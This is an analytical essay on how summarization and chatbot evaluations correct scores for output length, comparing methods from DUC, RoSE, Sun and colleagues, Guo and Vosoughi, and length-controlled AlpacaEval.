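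### Comparing summaries of equal length

The simplest correction is DUC's: give every system the same target length. For systems whose length can't be controlled, Napoles and colleagues proposed a rule. System A beats system B only if:

- their outputs are equally long and A scores higher, or
- A's output is shorter and A scores at least as well.

The rule is based on the assumption that extra words tend to raise a score, so a system that scores as well with fewer words must be using them better. Extra words do tend to raise recall, but F1 falls once summaries get long enough, and a shorter summary can then score higher simply because it is shorter.

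The rule also leaves most comparisons undecided. If we score the 12 systems in RoSE by the share of reference facts in their summaries, the system with shorter summaries does at least as well in only 12 of the 66 pairs. For example, CTRLSum beats GSum because it included 44.6% of the facts in 70.6 words, while GSum included 44.5% in 77.6. But GSum included 8.07 percentage points more of the facts than GLOBAL and used 22 more words, so neither wins.

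Napoles and colleagues recommend that researchers publish results at several lengths so that more comparisons are possible. They praise a 2009 study by Trevor Cohn and Mirella Lapata, whose compression system kept about 15 percentage points more of the text than the system they compared it with. Cohn and Lapata reset their system to match the other system's output length and found that it still scored significantly higher on automatic measures.

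A researcher can ask a language model for a summary of a given length. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, tested how well Llama 3 8B meets a requested length when it summarizes video transcripts. The last column of the table shows the results when the model revised any summary that missed the target by too much. It wrote several revisions, and the researchers kept the one closest to the target.

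| Words requested | Average words written | Close enough to target | Close enough after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.6 | 79.7% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 97.9 | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| 150 | 136.9 | 55.6% | 99.7% |
| 200 | 169.8 | 26.8% | 87.8% |

Revision didn't seem to harm the content. On CNN/Daily Mail, with each reference summary's length as the target, revision raised length compliance from 67.7% to 99.7% and left ROUGE-1 almost unchanged (30.4 before, 30.5 after).

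This model's control of length depended heavily on the unit. Only 7.0% of its summaries came close enough to a target of 150 characters, so it would have struggled with DUC's byte limits. It almost always wrote the right number of sentences, but one-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while the sentences in eight-sentence summaries averaged 22. Equal sentence counts therefore don't guarantee equal lengths. Asking for a "short" summary produced 127 words on average, compared with 162 without that instruction.

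Llama 3 8B is a small, older model. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models and found that most followed short length targets reasonably well but got much worse beyond a certain length. Models that reason before answering did best. News summaries are short, so recent models can probably hit their targets, but researchers still need to count the words. If one model writes 170 words when asked for 200 and another writes 200, length again confounds the comparison.

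A matched length may also be unnatural for some systems. If a system normally writes 60-word summaries, its results at 100 words may be a poor guide to the summaries its users get.

### Dividing by the score of random sentences

Sun and colleagues left the summaries alone and adjusted the scores. They divided each system's F1 by the F1 of randomly chosen sentences with the same average length:

normalized score = system's F1 / random sentences' F1 at that length

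They averaged the scores from ten runs of random selection and interpolated between the lengths they had tested. A normalized score of 1.40 means that the system scored 40% higher than random selection. Some of their 16 systems rose or fell substantially in the ranking.

| System | Words | F1 | Rank | Normalized score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 1 | 1.517 | 2 |
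| Latent extractive | 82 | 0.409 | 3 | 1.384 | 6 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 4 | 1.351 | 11 |
| Pointer-generator, less repetition | 62 | 0.392 | 5 | 1.403 | 5 |
| Latent compressive | 43 | 0.362 | 14 | 1.473 | 3 |

Many neural systems had failed to beat a baseline that uses the article's first three sentences as the summary. After the correction for length, this baseline fell behind the pointer-generator with its mechanism against repetition. The latent compressive system, which shortens the sentences chosen by the latent extractive system, rose from 14th to third. Across all 16 systems, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.19.

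The method assumes that length helps every system in the same proportion as it helps random selection. But good systems gain less, because they have already found many of the matching words. For example, TextRank's normalized score fell from 1.331 at 50 words to 1.259 at 71, although it selected sentences in the same way both times. Sun and colleagues concluded that the shorter version was more effective, but the division may instead correct too much for length. An extractive system that selects the whole article must score exactly 1, however well it ranks the sentences.

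This makes the new rankings less certain. The pointer-generator leads the first three sentences by 0.052, and its summaries are 23 words shorter. TextRank lost 0.072 over 21 words, so overcorrection could account for much of that lead, although length probably matters less for these somewhat longer summaries. The latent compressive system's summaries are 39 words shorter than those of its extractive counterpart, so its rise is uncertain for the same reason.

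Sun and colleagues tried a similar correction on human ratings. They divided each system's informativeness rating by the rating that opening sentences of the same length received in a separate experiment.

| System | Words | Informativeness | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 31.3 | 2.96 | 0.75 |
| Pointer-generator (Newsroom) | 41.5 | 3.10 | 0.73 |
| TextRank | 49.1 | 3.16 | 0.71 |
| Pointer-generator (part of Newsroom) | 68.4 | 3.28 | 0.68 |
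| Pointer-generator (CNN/Daily Mail) | 71.4 | 3.22 | 0.66 |
| First three sentences | 78.8 | 3.36 | 0.67 |

After the correction, the system with the lowest rating came out highest. That could be partly right, since the fragments represent the best that copying from the article can achieve. But the new ranking almost exactly follows length, shortest first. The original ratings differed by at most 14%, while the numbers Sun and colleagues divided them by differed by about 27%, so the correction affected the ranking more than the ratings did.

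The divisors also have two faults. The shortest summaries in the separate experiment averaged 38 words, so we estimated the 0.75 for 31 words by extending the line between the two shortest lengths. The first three sentences also score 0.67 when compared with opening sentences of the same length, though they should score about 1. Raters in the separate experiment compared the summaries with a reference and gave much higher ratings, so the two sets of ratings aren't on the same scale. A better test would have the same raters judge both the systems and the baseline on the same articles.

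### Penalizing summaries longer than the reference

Sun and colleagues considered a penalty for departing from the reference's length, but decided that it would treat that length as ideal, which they called "a fairly strong assumption". Liu and colleagues later made that assumption in RoSE, for summaries longer than the reference. If a summary has s words and the reference has r:

adjusted score = share of reference facts found × exp(min(0, (1 − s/r) / α))

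Summaries no longer than the reference keep their full score. With α set to 2, as it was for CNN/Daily Mail, a summary twice as long as its reference keeps 61% of its score. A larger α weakens the penalty.

| System | Words | Facts found (%) | Rank | Adjusted score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRLSum | 70.6 | 44.58 | 1 | 36.13 | 2 |
| GSum | 77.6 | 44.47 | 2 | 34.87 | 4 |
| BRIO | 69.6 | 44.03 | 3 | 37.20 | 1 |
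| MatchSum | 75.0 | 42.50 | 4 | 33.69 | 7 |
| SimCLS | 62.9 | 40.47 | 6 | 36.01 | 3 |
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 36.40 | 12 | 34.07 | 5 |

GLOBAL rises from last place to fifth, and GSum's lead over it shrinks from 8.07 points to 0.80.

Liu and colleagues call this a "redundancy penalty", but the formula depends only on word counts. The summaries "Police killed the gunman after a bank siege" and "Police killed the gunman; officers shot him dead" both have eight words, while the reference, "police killed the gunman", has four. The formula therefore reduces both scores to 61% of their original values, although only the second summary repeats information.

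The strength of the penalty is also hard to justify. Liu and colleagues tried different values of α on each collection and kept the one that removed the correlation between length and adjusted score across summaries. They settled on an α of 2 for CNN/Daily Mail, 5 for the news collection XSum and 0.5 for the dialogue collection SamSum. A summary 50% longer than its reference therefore loses 22% of its score on CNN/Daily Mail, 10% on XSum and 63% on SamSum. These values depend on how the tested systems behaved, and nobody asked readers how much an extra word bothers them. On XSum, the penalty didn't change the order of the eight systems.

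### Adjusting by a predicted score

Guo and Vosoughi estimated the effect of length from the data instead of choosing a formula for it. To the three lengths that their Bayesian network already used to predict a metric's score, they added the identity of the system. For each summary, the network makes one prediction at its actual length and another at the reference's length. The adjustment then removes part of the difference:

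adjusted score = s − α × s × (prediction at actual length − prediction at reference length) / prediction at actual length

Here s is the original score, and α sets how much of the difference to remove. Suppose a summary scores 0.42, and the network predicts 0.40 at its actual length and 0.36 at the reference's length. With α at 1, the adjusted score is 0.378.

Guo and Vosoughi's explanation of the formula contradicts the printed equation. In the text, they divide by the prediction at the reference's length, which gives 0.373 in this example. The instructions they published with their code identify the script that adjusts the scores, but don't give its formula. The printed equation is more plausible, because with α at 1 it simply multiplies the score by the ratio of the two predictions. The two versions barely differ at the strength that worked best, an α of 0.25, where they give 0.410 and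 0.408. They would differ more if the predictions were far apart.

A second problem could have a larger effect. As Guo and Vosoughi describe it, the adjustment would correct for a summary's length relative to other summaries, not relative to its reference. The network sorts the summaries into ten groups by length, separately does the same for the references, and uses the group numbers instead of word counts. The adjustment sets the summary's group number equal to the reference's. If all systems wrote 40% more than their references, a summary of middling length and a reference of middling length would both be in the fifth group, and the adjustment would leave the score unchanged.

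To test the method, Guo and Vosoughi ranked 14 systems by each metric and compared the rankings with human coherence ratings from SummEval. They also tested Sun and colleagues' method of dividing by the score of random sentences, and a version of their own adjustment that uses linear regression for its predictions. The table shows Kendall's tau for five of the 14 metrics and the average over all 14.

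| Metric | Unadjusted | Bayesian network | Linear regression | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| chrF | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Average of 14 metrics | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The Bayesian network helped most on average, but it made ROUGE-1, the most familiar of these scores, agree less with human ratings. That drop of 0.06 is small, since it means that about three of the 91 pairs formed by the fourteen systems switched order. The gain for chrF corresponds to about 13 pairs and is easier to believe, especially as chrF was among the metrics that rose most with length when the references were wrong. Guo and Vosoughi tried nine correction strengths and reported the one that did best on the same ratings, which makes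 the gains look larger than they would be on new data. The ratings were also of coherence, which is an odd target for metrics that mostly measure content.

### Estimating a preference at equal length

Regression can adjust human ratings and AI judges' verdicts in a similar way. The team that trained summarizers on human preferences in 2020 fitted a logistic regression to its labelers' choices. In simplified form:

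probability of preferring A to B = σ(quality of A − quality of B + b × log(length of A / length of B))

The team estimated a quality value for each system and the effect of length, b, from the data. If the two lengths are equal, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the difference in quality remains. They used this equal-length case to calculate the length-adjusted preference of about 65% over the references.

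For the 1-to-7 ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the team used linear regression to correct for length. Summaries made of an article's first three sentences averaged 475 characters and were rated 6.23, while the reference summaries averaged 314 characters and were rated 5.54. The ratings of the three-sentence summaries rose by 0.34 points per 100 characters, so their estimated rating at the references' length is 6.23 − 1.61 × 0.34, or 5.68.

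We could equally well lengthen the references. Their ratings rose by only 0.14 per 100 characters, so at 475 characters they would score about 5.77, and the first three sentences would lead by 0.46. The lead at equal length therefore depends on which length we choose, because extra text raises the ratings of the two kinds of summary by different amounts.

Extrapolation can also give absurd results. The small model trained on Reddit preferences wrote summaries that averaged 166 characters and a rating of 4.86, and its rating rose by 1.28 per 100 characters. At the references' length of 314 characters, the same calculation gives it 6.75, higher than any rating in the study. But its summary lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 314 is about five standard deviations above its average, and the calculation is unreliable at that length. On the Reddit data, the team limited the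 length of the human-written summaries partly to make sure that their lengths overlapped with those of the model's summaries.

The best-known adjustment of this kind is for chatbots. AlpacaEval is a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predicted these verdicts with three terms:

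log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(difference in length / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The researchers removed the middle term and averaged the predictions to get the length-controlled win rate.

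The adjustment made it harder to win by writing more. Before the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo won between 22.9% and 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, depending on whether it was prompted to be concise or verbose. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were fairly short, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%, while a Mistral model with answers more than twice as long fell eight places.

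Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. *Length-normalized* win rates are divided by a function of the average difference in length. *Length-balanced* win rates give equal weight to the cases where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter. The first column of numbers shows how much win rates vary when models are told to be concise or verbose.

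| Win rate | Variation with prompt | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people choose between two models' answers. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 was not quite significant by the conventional statistical standard (p = 0.07). The closer match with Arena users suggests that GPT-4 favored length more than they did. It doesn't prove that the new score is free of length bias, because Arena users may favor long answers too.

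The last column describes a way to cheat. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length and predicted that GPT-4 would do well at equal length. This correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Discouraging large length effects in the regression reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the true rate.

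The same problem can arise without any manipulation if a model always writes long answers, because there are no short ones to show how it would do at the baseline's length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. It suggests prompting the model for answers of the missing lengths, which would replace part of the estimate with a measurement.

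### Scoring completeness and conciseness separately

The methods described so far each produce one number. Despite their penalty, Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality. Newer benchmarks, such as the one by Min and colleagues, report two scores. *Completeness* is the share of the key facts that a summary contains, and *conciseness* is the share of its sentences that contain a key fact.

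Suppose an article has ten key facts. System A covers five of them in four sentences, all relevant. System B covers seven in six sentences, one of which is irrelevant. A scores 0.50 for completeness and 1.00 for conciseness, and B scores 0.70 and 0.83. A reader in a hurry might choose A, and someone who won't read the article might choose B. A single score would hide this trade-off, as F1 did for GSum and GLOBAL.

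The two scores depend on the list of key facts, so a useful detail missing from the list counts against a summary's conciseness. A sentence that repeats a key fact still counts as relevant, so "Police killed the gunman. Officers shot him dead." would get full marks for conciseness unless the annotators credited each fact only once. Scoring by sentence also ignores padding within a sentence, so a system could improve its conciseness score by joining an irrelevant remark to a relevant sentence with "and". Word counts and a separate check for repetition would catch both the repetition and the padding.

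Asking raters for a general impression of conciseness is a poor substitute, since Sun and colleagues' verbosity ratings barely changed with length. Averaging the completeness and conciseness scores also produces a single number again, with a fixed trade-off between the two.

### Bias or information

The main objection to adjusting for length is that longer summaries may score higher because they contain more information. GSum's summaries include more of the reference's facts than GLOBAL's, and raters who prefer GSum for that reason aren't biased. Because including more facts takes more words, a length correction that nearly erases GSum's lead also removes some of the credit it deserves for being more thorough.

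An extra sentence can raise a summary's rating by adding a fact or by making the summary look thorough. Regression can't separate these effects because its length term includes both. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise, its length-adjusted win rate was 41.9% instead of 50%. The correction may have been incomplete, or the concise answers may have been worse.

One reply is that some of the effect of length clearly doesn't come from added information. Scores on several metrics rise with length even when the summary is compared with a reference for another article, and some AI judges prefer padded answers that add no new facts. This justifies removing some of the effect, but not all of it. Guo and Vosoughi recognize that quality explains part of the difference, and their adjustment worked best when it removed only a quarter of it.

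Another reply is that a summary is supposed to be short. The whole article is more informative than any summary of it, so information can't be the only standard, and length has to count against a summary. I find this more persuasive, but it changes the purpose of the correction. The RoSE formula then sets a penalty for length instead of removing a bias. With a 55-word reference and α at 2, each word over the limit reduces the score by about 0.9%, so a summary with 40% of the facts must add nearly four percentage points for every ten extra words to keep the same score. GSum included about 3.7 points more of the facts than GLOBAL per ten extra words, starting from 36%, so the two nearly tie. Whether the penalty is fair depends on the reader, and can't be determined by a statistical procedure that sets the correlation with length to zero.

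Where possible, researchers should measure the information in a summary directly. RoSE has both ratings and fact counts for the same summaries, so a regression could include both length and the number of facts found. If longer summaries still got higher ratings than shorter ones with the same number of facts, the case for bias would be stronger, though not conclusive, because the fact lists omit anything the reference's writer left out.

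### When to adjust

Adjusting scores for length makes sense when the question is which system chooses content better and length is easy to change. A developer who can get a longer summary by editing the prompt shouldn't pick a model because its default summaries are long. The best method is to run the systems again at two or three matched lengths, which requires no assumption about how scores change with length. If that isn't possible, regression is reasonable as long as each system's lengths overlap with the others'. Researchers should then publish the raw scores and average lengths next to the adjusted scores, and check whether a different correction gives the same ranking. For example, it would be better to describe the pointer-generator and the baseline that uses an article's first three sentences as close than to say that their order is reversed.

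Evaluators should report length separately when readers have different needs or when their needs are unknown, as with most general-purpose summarizers. With separate figures for completeness, conciseness and word count, a lawyer and a commuter can draw different conclusions from the same results.

Researchers don't need to correct scores for length when the summaries are already nearly the same length, or when the system's choice of length is part of what they want to test. They also don't need to when the test already penalizes extra words. For example, if people have two minutes to read a summary and answer questions about the article, a long summary helps only if its extra content is worth the time it takes to read.
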